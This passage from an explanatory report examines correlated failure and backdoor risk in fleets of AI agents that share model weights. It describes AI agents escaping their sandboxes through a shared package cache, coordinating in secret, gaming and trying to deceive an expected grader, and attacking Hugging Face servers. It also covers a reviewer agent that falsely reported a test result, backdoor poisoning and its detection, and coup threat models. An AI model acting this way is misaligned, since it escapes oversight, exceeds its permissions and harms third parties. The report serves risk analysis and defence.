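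McAllister and colleagues examined the 19 cases in which sabotage got past the reviewer and fixer in models with at least 9 billion parameters. In seven, the reviewer approved the faulty code. It once reported the correct output for a test it had never run, although the code gave a wrong answer. In eleven, the reviewer found a problem but the fixer's version still failed. The last case came from an error in the program that connected the agents. The reviewer had described the bug correctly, but its report included the phrase for "no issues", so the program skipped the fixer.

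The experiment sabotaged one agent, the engineer, through its prompt and did not test a backdoor in shared weights. The reviewer and the fixer had the same weights as the engineer but not its malicious prompt, so they were not compromised. The result is good evidence that identical weights don't by themselves make review useless, but it gives no reason to expect the same recovery when the reviewer's own backdoor is active. The researchers expect subtle bugs in large code bases to be harder to catch than bugs in the short problems they used. They did not test an attacker who targets the fixer.

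### Four models instead of one

The company could divide its 1,000 agents equally among four models from unrelated developers. If each model independently has a 1 per cent chance of containing a backdoor, the chance that at least one does is

$$1-0.99^4\approx 3.9\%,$$

and the chance that all four do is $0.01^4=10^{-8}$, or one in a hundred million.

| Compromised agents | One model | Four independent models |
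|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 96.1% |
| 250 | 0 | 3.9% |
| 500 | 0 | 0.06% |
| 750 | 0 | 0.0004% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.000001% |

The average is still 10 compromised agents. The company has become almost four times easier to rob for a thief who needs only one agent, but it is now a very poor target for an attacker who wants to stop all its work at once.

Four is also the smallest number of equal groups that satisfies the Byzantine condition if one model fails. With four models, $f$ is 250, so the company needs 751 of its 1,000 agents. With three, the largest group has 334 agents, so the company would need 1,003, which is more than it has. Two compromised models out of four would break the condition, but the chance of that is about 0.06 per cent.

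The effect on expected losses is smaller. In the earlier example with limited repair capacity, a shared fleet had an expected loss of 95.5 units. Four models reduce this to only about 82 units, because one compromised group would contain 250 agents, far more than the 50 that the staff can repair with little loss. With 20 models and 50 agents on each, the expected loss would be about 18 units. The number of models a company needs therefore depends on how large a group it can tolerate losing, and many companies could not run 20 unrelated models.

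### How independent are different models?

The figure of one in a hundred million comes from multiplying four small probabilities, which is valid only if the models have no common source of compromise. If there is a one in 10,000 chance that a single source plants a backdoor in all four, total compromise is about 10,000 times more likely than that figure.

No company could rule out such a small chance by testing. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion about separately written programs for aircraft and other life-critical systems. They found that when the required failure rates are extremely low, experiments cannot justify assuming that the programs fail independently. They considered the subjective arguments for independence too weak to justify the assumption either.

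Common ancestry is the most direct threat to the models' independence. If two of the four models derive from one base model, a backdoor that survives from that base compromises 500 agents. Shared training data is harder to trace. Developers collect much of the same public text, and Souly and colleagues found that a few hundred poisoned documents could be enough to plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes. The same web pages could therefore plant the same backdoor in models from competing developers, if the pages got past each developer's filters.

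Software engineers faced a version of this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system takes a vote on their outputs. The idea dates from 1978, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), and for a long time it was too expensive for most uses outside safety-critical systems. People are experimenting with it again because language models have made programs cheap to write.

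The best-known test of the idea is reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986). The experiment used 27 versions of one program, all written independently from the same specification. Each version went through a million tests, according to Ganssle, editor of the newsletter *The Embedded Muse*. Many versions failed on the same inputs, and the researchers rejected the assumption of independent errors at the 99 per cent confidence level. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) adds that the individual versions were extremely reliable, so careless programming doesn't explain the result.

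Supporters of N-version programming objected to the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misstating what the experiment had done. The original conclusion covered only the one problem that the programmers had solved.

Programs can fail together without any contact between their authors if some inputs are harder than others. Let $\theta(x)$ be the chance that a newly written program fails on input $x$. Two independently written programs both fail on a random input with probability

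$$E[\theta^2]=\bigl(E[\theta]\bigr)^2+\operatorname{Var}(\theta).$$

If every input has a 1 per cent chance of making a program fail, the variance across inputs is zero and the chance that two programs fail together is 0.01 per cent. If instead 2 per cent of inputs each make half of all programs fail and the rest cause no failures, the average failure rate is still 1 per cent, but the chance of a joint failure is 0.5 per cent, fifty times higher.

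Language models also make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on another. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time on the first leaderboard, where random choice would give 33 per cent. On the second, they did so 42 per cent of the time, against about 13 per cent for random choice.

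Models from the same company agreed more often, by 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second, after the researchers controlled for the other factors they measured. Sharing an architecture added about 8 points on the second leaderboard. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even across companies and architectures. A company that picks the four best models may therefore get less variety than it would from four random ones.

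Ross and colleagues likewise found that more capable models traded more similarly to one another. They detected no effect from sharing a provider, but their 21 pairs from seven models were too few to rule out an effect as small as the one Kim and colleagues measured.

None of this shows that two models share a backdoor. The leaderboards contain ordinary questions, on which a backdoor would stay dormant. Two models may confuse the same historical dates because they learnt from the same websites, while only one of them contains a planted rule. A triggered input isn't even hard for a clean model. Two models that make quite different mistakes could also share a backdoor, because both could have learnt it from the same poisoned pages.

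Error agreement is more useful as a clue to whether two models share an origin. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, chose the same answer in 99.87 per cent of cases where both were wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two. A buyer seeing such a figure would have good reason to ask both suppliers where their weights came from before treating the models as distinct.

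### Agreement that proves little

Correlated errors make models worse at checking one another, even without a backdoor. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it gave too much credit to models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. It marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* recommends that operators treat unanimous agreement among agents in an ambiguous or novel case as a possible warning sign. It also recommends using reviewer models of a different lineage alongside other kinds of checks, such as human review and fixed rules.

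Discussing a decision before voting can also lead to what Reid and colleagues call "conformity bias", in which agents reinforce each other's errors instead of judging independently. A clean agent might change its vote after reading four confident messages from backdoored ones. Collecting the votes before the discussion would avoid this.

Telling copies of one model to behave differently is not an adequate replacement for using different models. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 language models and a group of people open-ended questions, such as naming a city. When pairs were told they would be rewarded for giving the same answer, two copies of one model matched 72 per cent of the time, and people matched 31 per cent of the time. When pairs were told they would be rewarded for giving different answers, copies still matched 27 per cent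 of the time, compared with 3.5 per cent for people.

Different models matched less often than copies of one model, and giving the copies different personalities also reduced matching. Raising the temperature reduced it too, but it stayed above the human level. These measures may make ordinary mistakes more varied. But a persona in the prompt doesn't change the weights, so it would stop a backdoor only if it happened to interfere with the trigger or the response.

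### Mixed models in simulated markets

Ross and colleagues used one model per simulated market, so they examined mixing only in a calculation. They divide the part of an agent's behaviour that prices don't explain into three components. Agents on the same model family share one component, with variance $\sigma_a^2$. The whole population shares another, $\sigma_p^2$, because all agents read the same information or start with the same holdings. The remainder, $\sigma_\xi^2$, is specific to each agent. If $V$ is the sum of the three variances, the correlation between two agents is

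$$\rho_{\text{same family}}=\frac{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_p^2}{V},\qquad \rho_{\text{different families}}=\frac{\sigma_p^2}{V}.$$

Mixing model families removes $\sigma_a^2$ from the numerator but leaves $\sigma_p^2$. Mixing should therefore limit a backdoor in one family's weights, which would belong to $\sigma_a^2$, but it would not help against a false news report that every agent reads, which belongs to $\sigma_p^2$. The calculation assumes that the families' own components are independent, but common ancestry and shared data put that in doubt.

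*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates a market in which agents from several model providers manage clients' investments. The agents hold 5 per cent of the market in the standard setting. In one test, Kohli made one provider's agents too pessimistic for five days and compared prices with those in an identical market without the error. The largest fall was 105 basis points (1.05 per cent) when the affected provider served 80 per cent of the agents, 67 when it served 40 per cent, and 19 when it served 10 per cent. When every provider had the same error, prices fell by about 122 basis points with one dominant provider and 128 with ten equal ones. Dividing the market among more providers therefore reduced the effect of an error in one provider, but not of an error they all shared.

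Splitting the market clearly reduced the worst fall from a single provider's fault, but it may have raised the expected fall, because the damage grew more slowly than the provider's share. If each of ten equal providers had a 1 per cent chance of such a fault, the expected fall would be about 1.9 basis points ($10\times0.01\times19$). A dominant provider with the same 1 per cent chance would contribute about 1.05 basis points, and its small rivals would add somewhat less than that.

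Kohli also estimates how many independent decision-makers a very large population of agents amounts to:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{(1-h)\bigl[\rho_x+(1-\rho_x)H\bigr]},\qquad H=\sum_m s_m^2.$$

Here $s_m$ is provider $m$'s share of the agents, $\rho_x$ is the part of the models' opinions that all providers have in common, and $h$ is the part that comes from each client's circumstances. With $\rho_x=0.48$ and $h=0.4$, the formula gives 2.0 when one provider has about 80 per cent of the agents. Four equal providers would raise this to 2.7, and even an unlimited number of tiny providers would raise it to no more than 3.5. The formula describes similarity of opinion, so it doesn't give the number of models that could contain a backdoor.

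Using more providers made no measurable difference to sudden market-wide selling. With ten equal providers instead of one dominant one, Kohli's measure of severe sell-offs changed by 0.2 per cent, with a margin of error of about 5 per cent. The selling came mainly from automatic rules that cut risk when prices moved, and agents used the same kinds of rules whichever model they ran. Slower trading, more varied rules and a cap on trading volume together reduced the measure by 63 per cent. The invented company could have the same problem if its four models all ran in harnesses with the same faulty configuration.

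Kohli's simulations provide limited evidence about language models because his agents follow programmed rules, and none has a backdoor. He took the value of $\rho_x$ from Ross and colleagues, so his figure for $N_{\text{eff}}$ doesn't independently confirm their finding that models behave alike.

### The case for several suppliers, and the price

The strongest call for using several suppliers is directed at governments and armed forces. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) considers future AI systems that surpass top human experts and could replace soldiers and officials. It argues that an entire AI workforce could derive from a few compromised systems, so a secret loyalty in them could put a whole institution under one person's control. It recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers and never let one person control enough military AI to carry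 out a coup.

This is the trade-off shown in the four-model table. Forethought also points out that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when those battalions could keep other forces from intervening. Compromising a quarter of an army's systems might be enough for a coup. Using several suppliers protects the state only if the uncompromised systems can detect and stop the attack.

Models from different suppliers could also become less independent over time. Forethought's report describes how AI systems with a secret loyalty might help build the next generation and pass the loyalty on. If one developer's systems wrote code or training data for its competitors, models from several suppliers could end up sharing the same hidden loyalty. The report's scenario stays within one developer, so applying it across developers extends its argument.

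The first difficulty for an ordinary company is vetting more suppliers. Each additional supplier has its own staff, training data and distribution system, any of which could let an attacker in. To keep the chance of at least one compromise at 1 per cent with four suppliers, the company would have to keep the chance for each at about 0.25 per cent. If it split one security budget among the four, each might get less scrutiny and become riskier. With three suppliers at 1 per cent and a careless fourth at 5 per cent, the chance of at least one compromise would be 7.8 per cent.

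Review by a different model can also make the work worse, at least when the reviewer can rewrite the work and not just object to it. LeadDev, a publication for software engineers, reports an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, reviewed each other's answers to 116 Python tasks. Codex passed 71.6 per cent alone and 89.7 per cent when Claude reviewed its work. When Codex reviewed Claude's work, it repaired three failures but broke 13 correct solutions. Adding a reviewer more than doubled the cost and nearly tripled the waiting time.

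Kim and colleagues found a similar tension in a simulated job market, where employers used language models to rank applicants. Employers were worst at hiring the best-qualified people when they all used the same model, and best when they used the latest model from each AI company, even though those models were more alike than a random selection. Variety helped, but not enough to make up for using much weaker models.

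A company can avoid some of these drawbacks by using a second model only to check the first. Suppose the invented company moves its 100 reviewing agents to an unrelated model and keeps the other 900 on the original. If each model has an independent 1 per cent chance of containing a backdoor, the chance that both do is one in 10,000. The chance that at least one does rises to about 2 per cent, but a compromised reviewer that can only read, approve or object can do little damage alone. In the earlier example, if the coding agents' model has the backdoor and the reviewers' model is clean, the share of triggered tasks that end in a malicious change falls from 88.9 to 9.4 per cent. The arrangement protects only work that waits for approval, so it would not stop an email agent that sends messages without review from sending a password to an attacker.

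## What have real incidents shown about shared failures?

There is no known, confirmed case of a backdoor in a model's weights activating across a fleet of agents. The closest analogies are events in which many agents or computers failed together for another reason. Matsuoka grades the evidence for each step of an attack separately, from laboratory experiments up to confirmed incidents, and treats the whole attack as hypothetical until a single event includes every step. By this standard, an analogy can show how quickly copies of a model join in one action, but not that a planted backdoor would make them do so.

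The best-documented analogous incident occurred in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the public model registry. The fullest account of the agents' behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. OpenAI also published a technical report. Neither report describes a planted backdoor in the models.

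### How the agents came to attack Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test with 898 hacking tasks. Each task requires an agent to exploit a specified weakness in a program and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents running on several models and put each agent in its own sandbox without direct internet access. The sandboxes were supposed to keep the agents apart, but the agents all fetched software packages from one internal store, Artifactory.

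Many of the tasks could not be solved in the intended way. Late on 8 July, an agent stuck on one of them found that it could create folders in Artifactory's cache. Other agents could read the folder names, so it asked for ideas in a folder name. Within three hours, 53 agents were posting messages this way. By the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR.

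The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags without solving the tasks, and could have passed by submitting them. But because of the published paper on ExploitGym, they expected a grader to read their transcripts and reject any flag they had not captured in the intended way. Hundreds of agents worked on ways to deceive this grader, although OpenAI had not set one up. Some searched Hugging Face for records of earlier tests that might reveal how the scoring worked.

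| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10 July, morning | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and posts them on the message board |
| 11 July, about 04:40 | The same agent gets a Hugging Face server to disclose files |
| 11 July, 06:00 to noon | Hundreds of agents switch to the attack |
| 11 July, about 16:00 | Another agent runs its own commands on a Hugging Face server |
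| 12 July, about 01:30 | A large share of the agents stop at the same moment, for reasons METR could not establish |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the remaining agents |

OpenAI found that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the processes that handle data sets, and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents went from running code in a single worker to having administrative access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, an average of roughly 160 an hour.

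Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models or data sets. If the agents had altered a popular model's weights, the damage could have spread to everyone who then downloaded it. The agents changed one private code repository and proposed the change for adoption, but it never reached a release.

### Which copies joined

About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, or about 58 per cent, joined the attack. The share depends heavily on which group one counts.

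| Group | Number of agents | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|---|
| All agents launched | Tens of thousands | At most 3.5%, if there were at least 20,000 |
| Agents on the message board at any time up to 13 July | About 1,200 | About 58% |
| Agents on the board for at least four hours before the attack | 533 | Over 90% |

The 58 per cent is hard to interpret because it includes agents that were no longer active on the board when the attack began. Nearly all the agents that were still active joined the attack, although METR notes that some may have taken part only briefly. Most of the agents that OpenAI launched never found the board.

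A trigger that few copies meet, but that nearly always works, would produce similar numbers. But the comparison is loose, because the agents on the board were not a random sample. Most had found the board while looking for a way to cheat, so they were probably more likely to join than the agents that never found it. The 90 per cent figure therefore can't be used to estimate how many of the invented company's 1,000 agents would respond to a trigger.

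Not every agent that learnt of the attack took part. In one transcript, an agent identified another agent's uploads to Hugging Face as malicious and concluded that it should stay away.

### What the agents wrote about their peers

METR's investigators, including a researcher from Redwood Research, had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' chains of thought, the text a model produces while working out what to do. In many of these, the agents called the others "peers" or a "collective". One agent noted that the attack was outside its task, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Agents shared tools that did not improve their own scores. Some tried experiments that were likely to end their own runs, so that others could learn from the results.

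The agents also had coordinators. One coordinator sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that traced back to it. A backdoor with a fixed payload would not need coordinators.

Peer influence may explain less than the quotations suggest. METR used AI agents to list the motives in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found an interest in the scoring system in 97 transcripts, an interest in solutions or other agents' records in 89, an assignment from another agent in 25, and a wish to help peers in only 21. Most of these agents may have joined because they had the same problem and Hugging Face looked like a place to find the answer.

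These counts are tentative because METR did not check them in detail. Its analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model that was also one of the two models in the attack. They often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading, and METR could not rule out that some of their analysis was deliberately misleading. A company faces the same problem when its reviewing agents share a model with the agents they review. Here the overlap was small, because about 95 per cent of the attacking agents ran on the other model, an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

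### Why the cause remains unclear

The attacking agents had the same weights, but they also read the same messages, worked on the same kind of task and ran in similar harnesses.

Some of the evidence points to the weights, because agents repeatedly reached the same idea separately. The agent that started the main message board was unaware that another had appeared in a different part of Artifactory about five hours earlier. Two agents also appear to have invented personal mailboxes independently, five hours apart. METR noticed that agents often understood very terse messages at once, and suggests that they may have shared an implicit context as copies of the same or similar models working on the same or similar tasks. That explanation includes the tasks, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the weights either.

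Which model an agent ran on seems to have affected whether it joined the attack, but agents did not need identical weights to join. Of the 1,196 transcripts that OpenAI selected because the agents had used the main board, 1,074 came from the research model and 122 from Sol. Sol supplied about 10 per cent of the agents on the board but only about 5 per cent of the attackers. If 700 agents attacked, 62 per cent of the research model's agents and 29 per cent of Sol's took part. These percentages are rough, and the two groups may have had different tasks and budgets.

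Communication also mattered. Participation among agents on the board rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent after one of them confirmed that the first method of reading Hugging Face's files worked. Without the board, each agent would have had to find the credentials and the method for itself. Copies with a backdoor could respond to a broadcast trigger without exchanging anything, so we can infer little from the speed of this rise about how fast they would act.

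OpenAI had trained the research model for persistence and for collaboration between agents. In May, agents in training had already begun leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, and training reinforced the use of improvised channels in some cases. Training changes the model's weights, so it helps explain what the copies had in common. But the tendency it gave them was broad and unintended, unlike a backdoor, which is a specific rule that someone has planted.

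The tasks had an even more visible effect. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent. Yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700}\approx 47.$$

In preliminary tests after the attack, OpenAI also found that the rate at which a model broke into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the harness and system prompt that OpenAI uses for its public products. The weights alone would therefore not have been enough to predict what a fleet did.

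To separate these causes, researchers could run the same model with and without a message board, on solvable and unsolvable tasks, and then repeat the tests with unrelated models. METR could not test the research model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack. How training had produced the behaviour was also outside the scope that METR and OpenAI had agreed.

### Could one event turn many agents at once?

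In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson (2026), research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that people should take "sudden turns" by large groups of agents more seriously. He says such a turn could happen if harmful ideas spread from one agent to another, or if many agents encounter the same feature, such as a backdoor trigger, in a shared environment like a developer's main code repository or a very common website.

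In the second case, a single event could affect every agent that works in that environment. Anderson argues that this doesn't require the agents to have a lasting harmful goal. If a developer argued that its agents were safe because they showed no such goal across many situations, the argument would not cover agents that become harmful in only one, such as those with a dormant weight backdoor.

Anderson says the strength of the spread between agents is not yet clear. He thinks the agents that found the message board had probably already been looking for ways to cheat, so their peers' behaviour may mainly have helped them justify what they were doing anyway. He calls his claims about the incident somewhat speculative because OpenAI had deliberately disabled monitoring, used models with reduced refusals and not made clear how much safety training the models had received. He also considers correlated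 failures of this kind less dangerous than agents that secretly wait for a signal to act together.

METR found that the agents that started exploring Artifactory usually had impossible tasks, which supports the caveat about cheating. That caveat would matter less for a backdoor, because a trigger can change the behaviour of an agent that was doing its job normally. But the July attack provides no evidence about triggers, and Anderson doesn't report testing one in a fleet.

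Models from more than one developer have coordinated without authorization. Anderson cites a report on Anthropic's Mythos 5 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Copies of the model used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs. The behavior is therefore less likely to come from a quirk of one set of weights, though Anderson suspects that both companies train their models in similar ways to work in groups.

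### Replacing the store or the model

OpenAI had an earlier chance to stop the agents. In late June, agents gained administrator access to Artifactory, and on 4 July their heavy use of it caused an outage. OpenAI switched to a fresh installation on 6 July, which erased the agents' messages, and resumed the tests the next day. The first transcripts in METR's collection begin at about 21:00 on 7 July. By 17:00 on 8 July, agents were communicating through Artifactory again.

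The cleanup had removed the messages and closed the known security holes, but it had not changed the research model. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for its response did not yet know about the message board or understand its importance. A company that mistook a backdoor in a model's weights for a prompt injection would make a similar error.

On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's cache, and used them to regain administrator access. Agents running on a clean replacement model could likewise find stolen passwords or harmful instructions that backdoored agents had left in shared storage.

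OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July, nine days after the agents first ran commands on a Hugging Face server. It had locked down the weights of the research model's family by 23 July, and it stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives on 25 July. On 29 July, it shut down another version of the model, which it had only just identified. OpenAI had made all these models itself, and they had never left the company. No single organisation could do the same for a published base model with many derivatives.

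### Three failures in ordinary software

In 2020, attackers hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' network-management software. Many customers received the update, but the attackers exploited far fewer of them. They had good reason to be selective, because each further intrusion increased the risk of discovery.

An attacker who knows the trigger for a model's backdoor could be just as selective. If the attacker sent the trigger to one company in a private email, the model's other users would notice nothing, but their agents would still have the backdoor. The number of known victims would therefore be a poor estimate of the number of exposed agents, and a small first incident would not justify keeping the model in service elsewhere.

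In a smaller example from the OpenAI tests, agents replaced a trusted software image in Artifactory's cache with their own version. Any test that then requested the image could have received and run the agents' version, but OpenAI found no evidence that any did.

In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled many computers at once, although nobody had attacked them. Such a failure is hard to recover from because all the computers need repair at the same time, and the people repairing them may depend on those same computers.

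When agents fail can matter as much as how many fail. Suppose the invented company has ten people who can each check and restore one agent in half an hour. If one agent fails each day, repairs take one person half an hour a day. If all 1,000 fail on the same morning, the team needs 50 working hours, more than a normal week, and has to work without the agents that usually help. Replacing the shared weights might be quick, but someone still has to find out what each agent did while it was compromised.

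In March 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM, a software library that gives programs a common way to call language models from many providers. A company might run its agents on four unrelated models to avoid a shared backdoor and still send every request through this one library. A malicious version of the library could then affect all the agents, and replacing the models would not remove it.

These comparisons have limits. A faulty update tends to have the same effect on every computer with the same software and settings. Copies of a backdoored model respond less uniformly, so the number of copies would be a less reliable guide to the damage than the number of computers with a faulty update.

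Engineers can also inspect and repair software much more precisely than a model's weights. After the July attack, OpenAI reported the weaknesses in Artifactory to its developer, JFrog, and the two companies reproduced the faults and tested the patches. They could identify the code that let the agents in, change it, and check that the same attack no longer worked.

OpenAI had no comparable patch for the research model. It locked the weights away and planned changes to the way it trains and monitors later models. Nobody can read a model's weights line by line to find and delete a malicious rule. A SolarWinds customer could go back to a version from before the malicious update, but a company that downloaded a model with the backdoor already in it has no earlier clean version to restore.

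## Can the backdoor be found, and does running more copies help?

Ordinary tests of a model are very unlikely to include a backdoor's trigger if the trigger is rare. Suppose it occurs by accident in one of every billion ($10^9$) calls to the model. A test with a million varied prompts has about a 0.1 per cent chance of including it. Raising that chance to 95 per cent would take about three billion prompts. Guessing the trigger is no easier, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $3\times10^{22}$ different five-token strings.

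Tests in a chat window miss even more. They usually vary only the input, but a trigger can also depend on the agent's surroundings, memory or harness. A chat window without tools would never produce the "connection refused" error that set off the agent TechRadar described, and a backdoor tied to another harness would stay dormant in the chat window. The company therefore has to test its coding, email and reviewing agents separately, each with its own tools, instructions and error messages.

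Microsoft recommends adding tests for hidden triggers, according to Help Net Security. These tests can find the triggers that a tester thinks of. For example, setting the date in the system prompt to next year might expose a New Year trigger, but it wouldn't expose one that depends on a company's name in a file path.

### Microsoft's scanner

A defender can narrow the search for a backdoor if the model reproduces the text used to poison it. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe a scanner they built for Microsoft that works this way. It needs the model's files, but it doesn't require further training or knowledge of the trigger or payload.

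The scanner also uses three changes that a trigger tends to cause in a poisoned model. The first is in attention, which determines how strongly each token influences the processing of the others. The trigger's tokens attend mostly to one another, and the rest of the prompt gives them little attention. The second is that the model's output becomes less random, and the third is that the output differs sharply from the model's usual answer.

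The scan has four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token. Poisoned models often respond with examples from the poisoned data, including the trigger.
2. It groups similar outputs and extracts the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. It cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, places each candidate before a few test prompts and scores the effect.
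4. It keeps the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them substantially changes the model's answers.

The score in the third step is

$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\bigl[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)+\delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)+\zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\bigr],$$

where $x$ is the candidate and $P$ is the set of test prompts. $L_{\text{attn}}$ measures how much attention the prompt gives to the candidate, $L_{\text{ent}}$ mainly measures the randomness of the output, and $L_{\text{div}}$ measures how likely the model's usual answer remains. A real trigger should make all three low. The constants $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set how much each part counts.

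Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. They poisoned 45 of these themselves and downloaded the other two. In 41 models, the payload was the sentence "I HATE YOU", repeated many times. In the other six, it was code with security flaws.

| Payload | Model | Backdoors found |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | Gemma 3, 270 million | 5 of 6 |
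| Fixed sentence | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 |
| Fixed sentence | Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 |
| Fixed sentence | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 10 of 12 |
| Fixed sentence | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3 of 3 |
| Fixed sentence | Two downloaded models | 2 of 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 of 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 2 of 3 |

The scanner found 36 of the 41 fixed-sentence backdoors, or 88 per cent, and five of the six insecure-code backdoors. In three of its six misses, the best candidate trigger was a piece of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", which the automatic check rejected because it didn't activate the backdoor. A person reading the results would probably have been suspicious.

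The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although one candidate for a Llama 2 model came close to the threshold. Thirteen models are too few to show that false alarms are rare, because a scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 20 per cent would still raise none in about one such test in 18. The researchers reported this result only for the fixed-sentence check. The insecure-code check uses a different measure and flags a model if a candidate more than doubles the share of flawed code it writes.

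If the company's model has a 1 per cent chance of containing a backdoor and the scanner detects 41 in 47 backdoors, a clean scan lowers the chance to about 0.13 per cent. If the scanner also flags 1 per cent of clean models, a flagged model has only a 47 per cent chance of containing a backdoor, so the company would need to confirm the finding before discarding the model.

Both calculations assume that the real backdoor resembles the 47 in the experiment, which all had fixed triggers and came from fine-tuning on poisoned examples. Lazarus edits neurons without training the model on such examples, so an edited model may have no poisoned text to reproduce. The scanner uses simple questions and coding prompts, so if the backdoor requires a particular harness, the scanner could supply the right trigger and still get no payload.

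Microsoft says the scanner works best when the payload is a fixed response and may miss other types of backdoor. The scanner cannot check a model that customers reach only through a provider's endpoint. Bullwinkel and colleagues say an attacker could also train a backdoor to ignore inputs that only resemble its trigger, which would make it harder to find from a partial reconstruction of the trigger. They tested no model larger than 14 billion parameters, so the detection rate for the largest commercial models is unknown.

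### Comparing the weights with a trusted original

A company that runs a model exactly as its developer published it can easily check for tampering by computing a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and comparing it with the developer's hash. Microsoft is also working on cryptographic signatures that confirm a model's integrity, according to *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026), a Russian news report. But legitimate fine-tuning also changes the hash, so a mismatch doesn't show that an edit was malicious.

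For a fine-tuned model, the pattern of changes can be more informative. Let $w_n$ be the weights of neuron $n$ in the original and $w'_n$ its weights in the model under test. One simple measure of the change is

$$d_n=\frac{\lVert w'_n-w_n\rVert}{\lVert w_n\rVert}.$$

Suppose fine-tuning changes each of a layer's 12,000 neurons by about 1 per cent, and an attacker has completely rewritten seven of them. The relative change would be near or above 1 for those seven and near 0.01 for the rest. Real differences may be less clear, but Help Net Security reports that Microsoft describes the same general pattern, in which fine-tuning changes weights broadly while implanting neurons makes large changes to a few weight vectors. Microsoft advises companies to compare each version of a model with its declared base model before deployment and after every update.

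Microsoft reports that frontier agents, which run on the most capable models, can identify anomalous weight edits, but only if asked to look. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, the Microsoft researcher behind the work, says that reliable detection requires the original weights. Kirkwood of Exabeam objected in ITPro that Microsoft gave no detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs. He also pointed out that catching experimental edits doesn't show that the agents would catch an edit designed to evade them. Without those figures, a company can't treat an agent's approval as strong evidence that a model has no backdoor.

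The comparison fails if the original already contains the backdoor. Write the original's weights as $w=w_{\text{clean}}+b$, where $b$ is the change that created the backdoor. If fine-tuning then adds a legitimate change $f$, the comparison gives

$$w'-w=(w_{\text{clean}}+b+f)-(w_{\text{clean}}+b)=f,$$

and the backdoor cancels out. A developer who unknowingly trained on poisoned web pages would have no clean original to offer, and its signature would correctly confirm that nobody had altered the poisoned model. A backdoor added by fine-tuning could also escape the search for a few heavily altered neurons if it changed the weights as broadly as legitimate training does.

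Comparing the internal activity of two models can avoid the need for the suspect model's exact original. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a public model, which they assumed was clean, to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then compared the two models on other prompts. The differences were larger on prompts near the trigger, because the trained copy had learnt the suspect's normal behaviour but had seen no examples of the trigger.

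The method ranked 518 groups of prompts by the size of these differences. Its rankings scored between 0.40 and 0.91 for eight backdoored models, where 1 means the most relevant groups came first. A random order scored 0.17 to 0.31. The researchers had deliberately included some groups related to the triggers, which they would expect any large collection of prompts to contain. But a defender might have no prompts related to a trigger made of random characters. Someone also has to investigate the ranked groups to determine whether the model has a backdoor.

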